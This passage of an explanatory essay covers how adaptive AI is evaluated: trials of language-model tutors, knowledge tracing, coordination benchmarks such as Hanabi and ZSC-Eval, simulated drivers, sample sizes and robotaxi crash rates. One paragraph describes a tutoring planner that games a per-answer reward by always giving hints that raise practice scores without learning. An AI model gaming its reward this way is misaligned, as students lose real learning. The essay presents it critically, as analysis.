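A tutor built on a language model adapts differently. It writes each reply from its instructions and the conversation so far, so anything the student has typed can affect the next reply. It can respond differently to 4/6 and 2/5, which knowledge tracing can't do. But it doesn't normally keep an explicit estimate like L that an engineer could inspect, and it has no information about earlier lessons unless someone supplies the records.

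The LearnLM Team at Google and the British maths platform Eedi tested such a tutor in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial ran for seven weeks with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, she received either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. Each chat went at random to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM wrote and could rewrite it.

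| Support after a mistake | Correct on retrying the question | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The retry figures are a poor measure of learning, since a tutor has just talked the student through that same question. The last column is more informative. It shows LearnLM ahead of human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the interval runs from -1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. And since qualified teachers approved every message, the trial doesn't show how the model would do alone.

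It also doesn't test adaptation, because all three groups got help that fitted their mistakes. Even the prewritten hints depended on which wrong option the student had picked. The groups differed in whether students could talk to anyone about the mistake.

The teachers' corrections are better evidence of what LearnLM missed. The teachers sent 74.4% of its messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Of the changes they made, 44.3% concerned pacing and 19.5% concerned tone. LearnLM could identify a student's probable misconception, but not how much patience she had left. It kept asking students to explain their reasoning after they had got the answer and wanted to move on, and some lost interest altogether. It also couldn't recognise a student it had helped before, because its prompt contained nothing about past sessions.

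Eedi's *Launched* describes a second trial with Google DeepMind, a 12-week study of 1,525 students in ten schools. Two of its four groups get the same supervised AI tutor, but only one group's tutor also receives information about the student, so comparing them directly tests whether adapting to the student helps. Eedi planned to share results in summer 2026, and none appear to be out yet. The trial's registry entry, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, states that most published evaluations rely on satisfaction ratings or short laboratory tasks.

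Several other trials test only whether having a tutor is better than not having one. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* is a planned test of Eedi with about 5,900 students during the 2026–27 school year. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes three four-week trials of the Medly science tutor in English schools, where control students could not open the relevant Medly lessons. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from AI that course instructors designed.

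### Better practice without more learning

A tutor can please its students and raise their practice scores without teaching them anything. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed this in high-school maths classes in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, one with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and one without AI. All three groups then took a test unaided.

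According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those without AI. The hint version's restrictions prevented the harm, but an evaluation based only on practice would have greatly overstated its benefit.

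The same thing can happen inside a planner. Suppose it earns a point for each correct answer and can offer a hint that raises the chance of one from 0.20 to 0.90 for a student who hasn't learned the skill. With our student at 0.30, the hint raises the expected score on the next exercise from 0.41 to 0.90, so the planner will give it every time, even if that leaves her nothing to work out for herself. Rewarding a later, unaided test would avoid this, but the tutor gets that result weeks after the decisions that produced it.

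Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards. A week later the gap was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

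How students used the AI seems to matter. Those who had it do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, but a week later, when they wrote unaided, they had no advantage. These students were only 9% of the AI users, though, so probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to work that way.

Experiments that randomly assign which students are steered are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six, in which some students used the same AI as the others but with a tutoring prompt, written guidance or a requirement to take notes. The steered students did better on later tests in four experiments, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and did no better in the other two.

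Trials also use different comparison groups, which makes their results hard to compare. Kestin and colleagues' 2025 study of a college physics course, for example, compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes, a more demanding test than a comparison with no help. Students could also choose how long to spend, so the result combines the effects of the tutor and study time. The table shows what the main trials compared.

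| Trial | Compared with | Result on later unaided work | Tests adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice without AI | 17% worse with the ordinary chatbot, no difference with hints | No |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Human tutors; prewritten hints | 5.5 points above human tutors, 10 above hints | No |
| Contractor and Reyes | Study without AI | 0.21 standard deviations higher after a week | No |
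| Chung and colleagues | The same tutor with a fixed order of problems | 0.15 standard deviations higher | Yes |

Asking students whether a tutor helped is a poor substitute for testing them. In Contractor and Reyes' trial, students who had worked without AI thought AI would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Students in the AI group guessed 3.0, so using the AI seems to make students' estimates more realistic.

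### Students who exploit help

Students adapt to their tutor too. If a program reveals the answer after the third hint, a student can ask for three hints and copy the answer, much as drivers might take advantage of a car that always yields.

Copying also makes the tutor's estimate unreliable. A student who can see the answer is right about as often whether or not she has learned the skill, so a correct answer is no evidence that she has learned it. If copying teaches her nothing, L should stay at 0.30. But a tutor that still assumes a guess rate of 0.20 raises L to 0.71, 0.93 and then 0.99, and moves her on after three copied answers.

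Knowledge tracing programs usually guard against this by counting only the first attempt at each exercise and treating a request for help as a wrong answer, according to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a teaching guide to the method. But the rule misjudges a cautious student who knows how to add fractions and asks for a hint to make sure. The program's estimate that she knows the skill drops from 0.30 to 0.19, and she learns not to ask. The rule also doesn't help if a student gets the answer from a chatbot in another window.

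Language-model tutors can refuse to give an answer but still reveal it through hints. Chung and colleagues told their chatbot to withhold answers until a student had made a substantial effort. In one chat, a student who had to write code to check whether a number is odd said he had no idea where to start. The chatbot told him to use the remainder, then confirmed that he needed an "if" statement. When he asked for the answer outright, it refused, but its hints had already given him almost all of it.

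Better-chosen problems may make students less tempted to ask a chatbot for the solution. Chung and colleagues had a language model rate each student's chats from 1 to 10, with low scores for trying to get answers and high scores for asking for explanations. Students given adaptively chosen problems scored significantly higher than the others, although both groups had the same chatbot with the same rules. A student whose problem is about the right difficulty probably has less reason to give up.

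The time a student takes is another clue. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as everyone else scored just as well in exams. A tutor could treat a very quick correct answer as weaker evidence of learning, but that would be unfair to students who are simply quick.

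It is less clear how common the problem is. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a growing habit of "cognitive surrender" and discusses a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*. That paper has not been peer reviewed, and FutureEd says the paper doesn't settle how much students use AI or how much harm AI does.

### Sorting students by inferred type

A tutoring system that gives weaker students easier work may keep them weak. If it decides early that a student is slow and sets her only easy exercises, she never gets a chance to show that she can do harder ones.

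The tutor's first guess about a student may also depend on the group she belongs to. Chung and colleagues' program predicted each student's starting point from a survey and her work in earlier modules. The course's baseline survey asked about gender and parents' education as well as experience with Python. A model that used all those answers could give two equally capable students different starting estimates.

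In knowledge tracing, a bad starting estimate does limited harm because the student's answers soon outweigh it, as long as the tutor sets exercises that let her show what she knows. A student whose estimate starts at 0.60 needs two correct answers in a row to raise it to 0.95. Starting from 0.30 takes three, and starting from 0.05 takes four.

A wrong slip rate does more lasting damage. Suppose a student can add fractions but slips 30% of the time because English is her second language and she often misreads word problems. She gets three in a row right with probability 0.34, compared with 0.73 for a student who slips 10% of the time. A tutor that assumes 10% for everyone treats each misreading as strong evidence that she can't add fractions, and more exercises don't correct this error.

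Here the unfairness comes from treating students alike. Even a tutor that doesn't sort students into types has a slip rate, a guess rate and an order of exercises, which somebody chose with a typical student in mind. The tutor needs more information about this student to judge her fairly. It would be better to estimate her slip rate from her own answers than to assign one based on her first language, since many people who learned English late read it well.

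The Taipei results are somewhat reassuring about expectations, since adaptive practice did not hold weaker students back on average. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations from it, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students at less selective schools also seemed to gain more than those at selective ones. But the evidence that weaker students gained more than others is weak. Based on the reported p-values, chance alone would produce a gap this large between beginners and the rest more than one time in ten. The program may also have underestimated some individual beginners, which an average would not show.

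That trial had a rule worth copying, which required every student to complete at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, regardless of the program's estimate of her ability. The researchers wanted the groups to have comparable exposure to difficulty, but the rule also guarantees that a student the program has underestimated gets a chance to correct the estimate. Some students will struggle with problems they aren't ready for, but that seems acceptable for six problems out of about fifteen.

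The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on how the estimate is used. If it only decides the next fractions exercise, the student loses a few minutes. But if the school turns it into a label such as "slow learner" and passes it on to next year's teacher, the student can't change it by getting the next question right.

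## Testing with simulated and unfamiliar partners

Researchers first test tutoring systems and merging cars with programs that simulate students and drivers, because testing every new version on real people would be slow for tutors and dangerous for cars. The results depend on which programs they choose, and Mirsky and colleagues complained in 2022 that research on ad hoc teamwork had no standard way to compare methods.

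### Cross-play, held-out partners and proxies

A cross-play test starts with several agents, say five, from separate training runs. Researchers pair each agent with a copy of itself and with each of the other four, run many games per pairing, and put the average scores in a five-by-five table. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. If the self-play scores are much higher, the agents have probably learned different conventions in each run, as in the game with ten levers.

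Agents from separate runs of the same training method may share a convention, so Jha and colleagues also paired agents trained by different methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) calls this test held-out cross-play. More generally, a held-out partner is one that took no part in the agent's training, though it may still closely resemble the training partners if the same procedure produced both.

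A proxy partner usually imitates recorded people. Researchers train a program to predict a person's next move from the game so far, then let it play. The program is inexpensive to run and can play as many games as needed, but one mistaken move can take it into a situation that no recording covers, where it is likely to make more mistakes. There are often few recordings to train on. For example, the human games released with Overcooked number about 16 per kitchen, according to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*.

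That paper also cites a warning that standard tests can fail to distinguish poor coordination from difficulty with unfamiliar situations. A new cook might leave an onion on a counter where no training partner left one, and the agent might then get stuck even if it understood the cook perfectly. Researchers can check for this by starting a game from the same position with a familiar partner. If the agent still gets stuck, poor coordination with the new cook isn't the cause.

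### How the choice of partners changes the ranking

The merge example shows how much a ranking can depend on the test partners. Suppose we run the same test on three cars. One always waits, one always goes, and one edges towards the line and goes only if the driver behind eases off. The table uses the earlier payoffs and probabilities, including the 1 point lost by edging.

| Car | With Y | With N | 30% of test drivers are Y | 50% are Y | 99% are Y |
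|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, then decide | 8 | -5.5 | -1.45 | 1.25 | 7.9 |
| Always go | 10 | -90 | -60 | -40 | 9 |

Each car ranks first with one of the three sets of drivers. The averages are all correct for their own sets, so "the best merging car" means nothing unless the set is specified. Publishing the scores for Y and N separately would let a city with a different mix of drivers work out its own ranking.

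### How researchers choose test partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, propose a way to build test partners independently of the training methods under comparison. They assume that a designer can describe the partners an agent will meet by what those partners like to do. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random preferences about events in the game and add them to the ordinary reward, so that the partner has its own habits but still wants to finish the task.
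2. Train this partner alongside a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the partner.
3. Count how often each best response causes each kind of event, and select the partners whose best responses differ most.
4. Add earlier versions of the selected partners, with which the best responses earn about half as much, to cover lower levels of skill.

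The third step keeps out partners who look different but require the same best response. Wang and colleagues measure the variety of the best responses by taking the determinant of a table of their similarities. For two best responses whose event counts are scaled to vectors of length 1, the determinant is 1 - c², where c is their similarity. The determinant is 0 if the two responses behave identically and 1 if they have nothing in common.

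Evaluators then divide the agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner. An agent that earns 40 of a possible 50 points gets 0.8, while one that earns 60 of a possible 120 gets 0.5. This stops a few highly skilled partners from dominating the result.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods using different test partners and compared these rankings with the ranking from games with people. The table shows the ranks in Counter Circuit. HSP trains an agent with partners that have hidden preferences, and COLE keeps adding partners during training.

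| Test partners | HSP | FCP | MEP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Imitation of people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

When the test partners were self-play agents, the method that worked best with people came fourth, and the method that was fourth-best with people came first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.10, and even that overstates how well this test predicts results with people, because plain self-play came last with every set of partners. Without plain self-play, the correlation is -0.8, meaning that methods that ranked higher with self-play agents tended to rank lower with people.

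In Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval partners and the imitation of people both reached a correlation of 0.90, and the self-play agents reached 0.70. A comparison of five methods in two kitchens is weak evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts results with people. Its partners also have artificial preferences, like HSP's training partners, so the test could favour HSP. The designer also has to think of the relevant events in advance, as an engineer has to think of the relevant types of driver.

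In the final step, Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the results to reduce noise. This would be a poor choice for cars, because if fewer than a quarter of the test drivers were type N, it would discard every collision caused by a car that always goes. Dividing by the best response's score also fails with N drivers, because that score is 0. Regret avoids this problem by subtracting the scores instead.

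Newer work tests agents with partners that are harder to work with or more like people. In the April version of *ConventionPlay* (2026), the test partners adapt, but each can follow only some of the possible conventions, so the agent has to probe to find out which. This version models the conventions on those seen in its training population. The October version instead builds its test partners from knowledge of the task, independently of any training population, which is a fairer test of how the agent copes with unfamiliar partners.

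In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) give simulated partners some of the physical limits of people. In their game, two players land a spacecraft together, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The limited partners take 140 to 190 milliseconds on average to react and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. Simmons and colleagues compare training methods by giving each the same number of training partners and testing the resulting agents with 50 held-out partners. They report preliminary evidence that the limited partners play more like people, and plan a study to check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulated partners.

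### Measuring adaptation itself

A high average score doesn't show that an agent adapts. Biswas and colleagues point out that training with varied partners can even produce a policy that ignores its partner. In the merge, if about 41% of drivers make room, a car that always waits regardless of the driver and a car that edges and bases its decision on the driver both average about 0.

The waiting car and the edging car can be distinguished by their regret with each type. Waiting has a regret of 10 with Y and 0 with N, while edging has a regret of 2 with Y and 5.5 with N. The edging car's regret is more even because it usually treats the two types differently. To compute regret in a larger task, researchers need a best response to every test partner, so they usually have to train another agent for each one. If that agent is poorly trained, the computed regret will be too small.

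An agent adapts to its partner only if its behaviour depends on what that partner did earlier. Low regret with every partner doesn't prove this, because one fixed policy may suit them all. Zhang and colleagues tested for adaptation by comparing an agent's actions in identical kitchens after different histories. A further test would replace the agent's memory of its current partner with its memory of another. If the score stays the same, remembering the current partner wasn't helping.

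Researchers can also measure how long the agent takes to adapt to its partner, for example by counting observations until its regret per step falls below a set limit and stays there. In the merge, they can count observations until the car's belief in Y passes 0.9. For a car that only watches, this happens within two observations with 49% of Y drivers and within four with 70%. The car's belief in Y also wrongly passes 0.9 with 4% of N drivers within two observations and 5% within four. A lower threshold would make the car faster but increase these errors, so speed is hard to interpret without the error rate.

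To measure recovery, researchers replace the partner partway through and record how much reward the agent loses before it fits the new one. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* does part of this by swapping the partner at step 1,200. It is useful to compare that loss with the same agent's loss when it meets the second partner from the start. In the merge, a car that has never seen an N driver before waits at once. A car that has just watched another driver ease off five times, and hasn't noticed the swap, needs at least five observations before it waits, and more if the new driver happens to ease off. The difference is the harm done by the old belief. But a car that always waits appears to recover instantly because it never changed, so researchers have to read the recovery time together with the regret.

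### Language models in a maze

In the maze test by Davidson and colleagues, two language models each see about half of the map. The researchers designed the test to separate skill at cooperating from skill at solving mazes. Each model first solved mazes alone with the full map, then alone with both partial maps, and then with a copy of itself that held the other partial map. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, with up to 50 turns of conversation per maze.

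The main score measures progress towards the goal. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the pair ends *b* steps from the goal, the pair scores (*a* - *b*)/*a*. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route gets 0.75. The table compares this score with the share of mazes that pairs solved.

| Model, paired with its copy | Average progress score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
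| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 even though its pairs almost never reached the goal, because the score includes partial credit. Partial credit helps researchers tell weak models apart, but the last column is more useful to anyone who needs the task finished.

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models, and again the ranking depended on the partner. When each opened the conversation with Grok 3 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.76 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.66. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the partner, GPT-4.1 did better, scoring 0.61 to Claude's 0.48. Some of this reversal may come from the grading, because two copies of Claude sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the rules arguably allowed but the grading software could not handle.

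Who spoke first also mattered. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 opened and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system and described its map in full. When it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style and plan only a few moves ahead. So o3 adapted to its partner, but this seems to have lowered the pair's score.

In a follow-up experiment, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model replaced o3, and that message alone substantially improved the results. Bringing o3 in later to help two weaker models was less effective, and it helped less the longer they had already been talking. A test of unfamiliar agents should therefore try both speaking orders, since a model that always goes second may look like a poor partner.

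### The Hanabi challenge

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints, and much of the skill is working out why someone gave a particular hint. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Because the meaning of a hint depends heavily on convention, Hanabi is a hard test of cooperation with strangers.

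Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built proxy partners from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on a website for Hanabi players. They first trained programs to imitate the players. These programs were fragile. When the three-player versions played with copies of themselves, about 71% of games ended with a score of 0. Dizdarević and colleagues then improved the programs through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation:

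loss = (1 - λ) · (self-play loss) + λ · (distance from the imitation)

A smaller λ lets the proxy become a stronger player but makes its play less like a person's. After this training, the share of three-player games that ended with a score of 0 fell to about 0.3%. The proxies gave hints about as often as people do, but they were somewhat worse than the original imitations at predicting people's moves. Both two-player proxies were right 63% of the time, a drop of 3 percentage points for one and 8 for the other.

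Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies on their own server so that entrants can't train with the proxies before the test. Each entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The researchers released only 3,079 human games for training. The table shows some of their two-player results.

| Method | Mean score | Median score | Error in predicting people's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
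| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| FCP | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Imitation of people | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

The proxies scored 22.76 with one another. Off-belief learning, a method designed for zero-shot coordination, came close to that score without seeing any human games. FCP and other-play have almost the same mean but very different medians, so other-play probably does well in most games but fails completely more often than FCP. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a failure is. A merging car can crash when it fails, so it should not be judged by its median score.

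In the last row, the program that imitates people predicts their moves best but plays worst. A few wrong moves in a game barely affect its average prediction error, but three mistakes reduce its score to 0. Researchers who check a proxy only by how well it predicts recorded moves could therefore test their agents with a partner that doesn't play like any person.

Language models did not do well at first. DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 with no special training in Hanabi, averaged 5.43 in the two-player game and 9.91 when its instructions described the players' conventions. In the three-player game, its score of 14.62 was the highest of any entrant, but no off-belief learning agent was entered. DeepSeek-R1 also played only 100 games instead of 1,000, and much stronger models have appeared since.

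The challenge measures how well an agent plays with proxies of one community, whose members all follow the same family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation. The proxies take their partner's earlier moves into account, but they don't learn from one game to the next as a person would.

### Simulated drivers

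The simplest way to test a self-driving car in simulation is to replay recorded traffic around it. But the recorded drivers can't react to the car, and the car that edges forward relies on other drivers reacting.

Suppose the recordings come from a road where nobody was signalling, so both types of driver eased off with probability 0.2. The edging car then goes in front of 20% of Y drivers and 20% of N drivers. With unchanged payoffs, its average payoff is -9, so in the test it ranks below a car that always waits.

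Simulated drivers that react can be wrong in the opposite direction. Many simulators contain drivers who brake whenever a car pulls in front of them. If every simulated N driver does this without trouble, going earns 10 with both types, and the most reckless car scores highest.

| Car | Replayed traffic | Drivers who always brake | Drivers as assumed in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
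| Edge, then decide | -9 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Always go | -40 | 10 | -40 |

Neither simulator ranks the cars correctly, and an engineer who used both would get two different wrong answers.

Researchers can make simulated drivers more realistic by training them on recordings of traffic. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition, entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and produce 32 possible continuations of eight seconds each. An entry scores higher for realism if what really happened is likely given its continuations, judged by features such as speed, distance from other road users and position on the road.

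A simulator can be tested by comparing its traffic with recorded traffic. This comparison is weaker evidence about how a driver would react to a move that rarely appears in the recordings, such as a car edging over to test the driver's response. A simulator could also score well overall but get a rare, dangerous reaction wrong, because the score averages over many ordinary moments.

Dizdarević and colleagues mention that Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied a similar method to driving, combining self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. That should produce simulated drivers that react sensibly and still drive somewhat like people. To check whether they react correctly, engineers would need recordings of merges in which the approaching car did different things in similar situations. They could then compare how often simulated and real drivers slowed down after each move.

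### Simulated students

A tutoring system can practise on simulated students, but this is circular if those students learn exactly as the tutor's own model predicts. The tutor will then look good for the same reason that self-play agents look good when paired with copies of themselves.

Doroudi and colleagues proposed in 2017 that researchers evaluate each teaching policy under several models of the student. One example is the choice between a worked explanation and two more exercises for the fractions student. The tutor starts with a probability of 0.19 that she has learned the skill, and the table gives the probability after each option under three assumptions about how she learns.

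| Assumption about the student | After the explanation | After two exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation teaches 40%, each exercise 15% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Explanation teaches 20%, each exercise 15% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Explanation teaches 40%, each exercise 5% | 0.52 | 0.27 |

If the explanation did better in every row, researchers would have a good reason to try it in class. It does worse in the second row, so they should first find out how many students learn from it. Without that row, they might have gone straight to a classroom trial and been disappointed.

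The method protects only against errors that the models don't share. All three models assume that she does the exercises herself. If she copies the answers and learns nothing from them, her probability after two exercises stays at 0.19, and every figure in the right-hand column is too high.

A language model can imitate a student more realistically, for example by answering 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 and explaining why. But the model can already add fractions, so it has to imitate a student who can't. Researchers would need to check whether it makes each mistake about as often as real students do, whether it keeps making the mistake until it is corrected, and how often an explanation corrects it.

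The last check matters most for comparing tutors. If the simulated student stops pretending not to know the method as soon as the tutor explains it, every explanation will seem to succeed. The test would then favour a tutor that explains everything, even if its explanations taught few real students.

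## Measuring cooperation with real people

Students may do well with an AI tutor because it adapts to each of them, or because it explains fractions clearly to everyone. Researchers can't tell which from the average test score. To find out whether adaptation helped, they have to vary how well the AI's behaviour fits each person while keeping everything else the same.

### Isolating adaptation

In tutoring, a yoked design can test whether adapting to the student helps. The tutor chooses lessons for one student based on her answers, and a second student gets the same lessons in the same order, whatever she answers. Researchers randomly assign the two roles within each pair. Both groups get equally difficult material, so if the first group learns more, it is probably because the lessons suited them. In the Taipei trial, the adaptive group got harder problems on average than the group with a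 fixed order, and a yoked group would have removed that difference.

Kalyuga and Sweller (2005) used the design with an algebra tutor in *Rapid Dynamic Assessment of Expertise to Improve the Efficiency of Adaptive E-Learning*. Students whose lessons adapted to their own progress gained more knowledge than their yoked partners.

The gain from adapting a single decision can be tiny. The fractions tutor should give a worked explanation to a student whose probability of knowing the skill is 0.19, and two exercises to a student at 0.93. Suppose half the class is at each level. If every student gets the lesson chosen for her, 73% of the class know the skill afterwards. If every student gets the lesson chosen for a random classmate, 71% know it, because half of them still get the right lesson. A course contains many such decisions, so the gains may add up.

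Yoking, where one student gets the replies written for another, doesn't work for conversation, because a reply to a student who typed 4/6 may make no sense to one who typed 2/5. Researchers can instead give two groups the same tutor but withhold information about the student from the tutor in one group, as Eedi and Google DeepMind are doing in their 12-week trial.

The equivalent for cars is a yoked car, which edges forward as usual but then goes or waits according to how a different driver reacted. When drivers are split evenly between the two types, the normal and yoked cars both go in 47.5% of merges. The normal car averages 1.25 points, but the yoked car averages -20 because it often goes in front of drivers who aren't making room. Responding to the right driver is thus worth 21.25 points. But that figure shouldn't be used to decide whether to install the system, since a car that always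 waits earns 0, only 1.25 points less than the normal car.

The yoked car would be too dangerous on a public road, so this experiment should be run in a driving simulator, with people driving the other car. On real roads, engineers could compare two versions of the software that obey the same safety limits. One would predict each driver's behaviour from what that driver has done so far, and the other would predict what an average driver would do.

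When the person also learns, researchers have to separate the person's learning from the agent's. Success rose over five episodes when people played with the agent that Biswas and colleagues trained, and learning by either one could explain the rise. To test this, researchers could replace the agent after the third episode with an identical copy that has no memory of the person. If success drops, the agent had learned something useful about its partner, but if it stays at the same level, the person probably did the learning.

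### How many people a study needs

Small studies can reliably detect only large effects. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. When each person tries both agents, a study needs about (2.8/d)² people, where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, which raises the chance of passing that threshold to 80%. When different people try each agent, each group needs about 2 · (2.8/d)² people, and d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

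| Study | Smallest effect it detects with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 25 people, each with both agents | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 73 people, each with both agents | 0.33 |
| 770 students in two equal groups | 0.20 |
| 3,140 students in two equal groups | 0.10 |

The first two rows match the sample sizes of the human studies by Biswas and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. In the Zhang study, each participant played in only one of two kitchens, so a comparison within one kitchen involves about 36 people and can reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 or larger. Both teams found significant differences between agents, but a study that can detect a difference in scores may still be too small to show what causes it.

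The third row is for a trial the size of the Taipei trial, which found an effect of 0.15. Its reported interval suggests that a trial that precise would reach significance only about 60% of the time if the true effect were 0.15. When such trials reach significance, they tend to overstate the effect, because an underestimate would have missed the threshold.

Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two tutors takes about 1,570 students in each group. If students also take a test beforehand, and its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them cuts that number by about half. Assigning whole classes to one tutor raises the number, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

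Small driving studies can miss rare, serious failures. In a trial of 25 merges, there is a 53% chance that the edging car never goes in front of a type N driver. Its average payoff would then be about 3.6 points, nearly three times the true value. The car's payoffs vary so much that it would take about 1,200 merges to show that it does better than always waiting.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a car fails at fewer than 1 in 10,000 intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. A car that failed at exactly that rate would have a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 of them without a failure. A clean record over 30,000 passages is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower. However, many acceptable cars would not pass this test. A car that fails at half the allowed rate has only a 22% chance of a clean record.

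If a car meets such an intersection once every 10,000 miles, the test takes 300 million miles. Waymo reports just over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. A software update partway through also makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current car. Companies could stage the encounters on a closed track, but an actor who knows the car is watching him may give clearer signals than a tired officer in the rain.

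### What researchers have measured so far

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on the subject. They classed 23 as single-shot designs in which nobody adapted. In 12 others, only the people adapted. The AI adapted in the remaining 15, and in 7 of those the people did too. Only 11 of the 50 observed anyone for more than one episode, and only 10 modelled any uncertainty about the person.

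These proportions don't describe the whole field, because Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover a range of mechanisms and included benchmarks and other resources. Still, they found strikingly little adaptation for a review of adaptive collaboration.

They recommend testing the same partners over repeated episodes and recording how much people rely on the AI over time. They would also compare the team's performance in each episode with that of the person or the AI working alone, whichever is better. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

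The standard suits a doctor and a program that both read the same scan, but it doesn't suit merging or tutoring. In a merge, neither car can complete the task alone. A tutoring system can add fractions by itself, but its purpose is to help the student learn to add them. It is more useful to compare the student's progress with what the same student would probably have made on a good fixed course.

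### Ratings and scores

In many studies, people rate how good a partner the AI was, and their ratings don't always match the scores. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had people play the card game with a rule-based program and with an agent trained by other-play. The scores were about the same, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program. In Overcooked, people rated CEC a better partner than E3T, although they scored lower with CEC.

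In the newer study by Zhang and colleagues, ratings matched scores, with CECP first on both. But people who have just delivered a lot of soup may rate their partner highly for that reason alone, so the match doesn't show that ratings are a good measure of adaptation. Researchers could check by comparing ratings from games that ended with the same score.

Ratings are worth collecting anyway, since students stop using a tutor that annoys them, even if it teaches well. Surveys about robotaxis, though, usually go only to passengers, when they should also go to other drivers, such as those who had to brake for the car.

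### Crash rates

The best independent evidence on how self-driving cars affect other road users comes from crash records. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four American cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often didn't report minor crashes, so the researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. They left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

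That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo, whose own figures cover more miles and a fifth city, Atlanta, claims 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the crash rates used to calculate the 82%.

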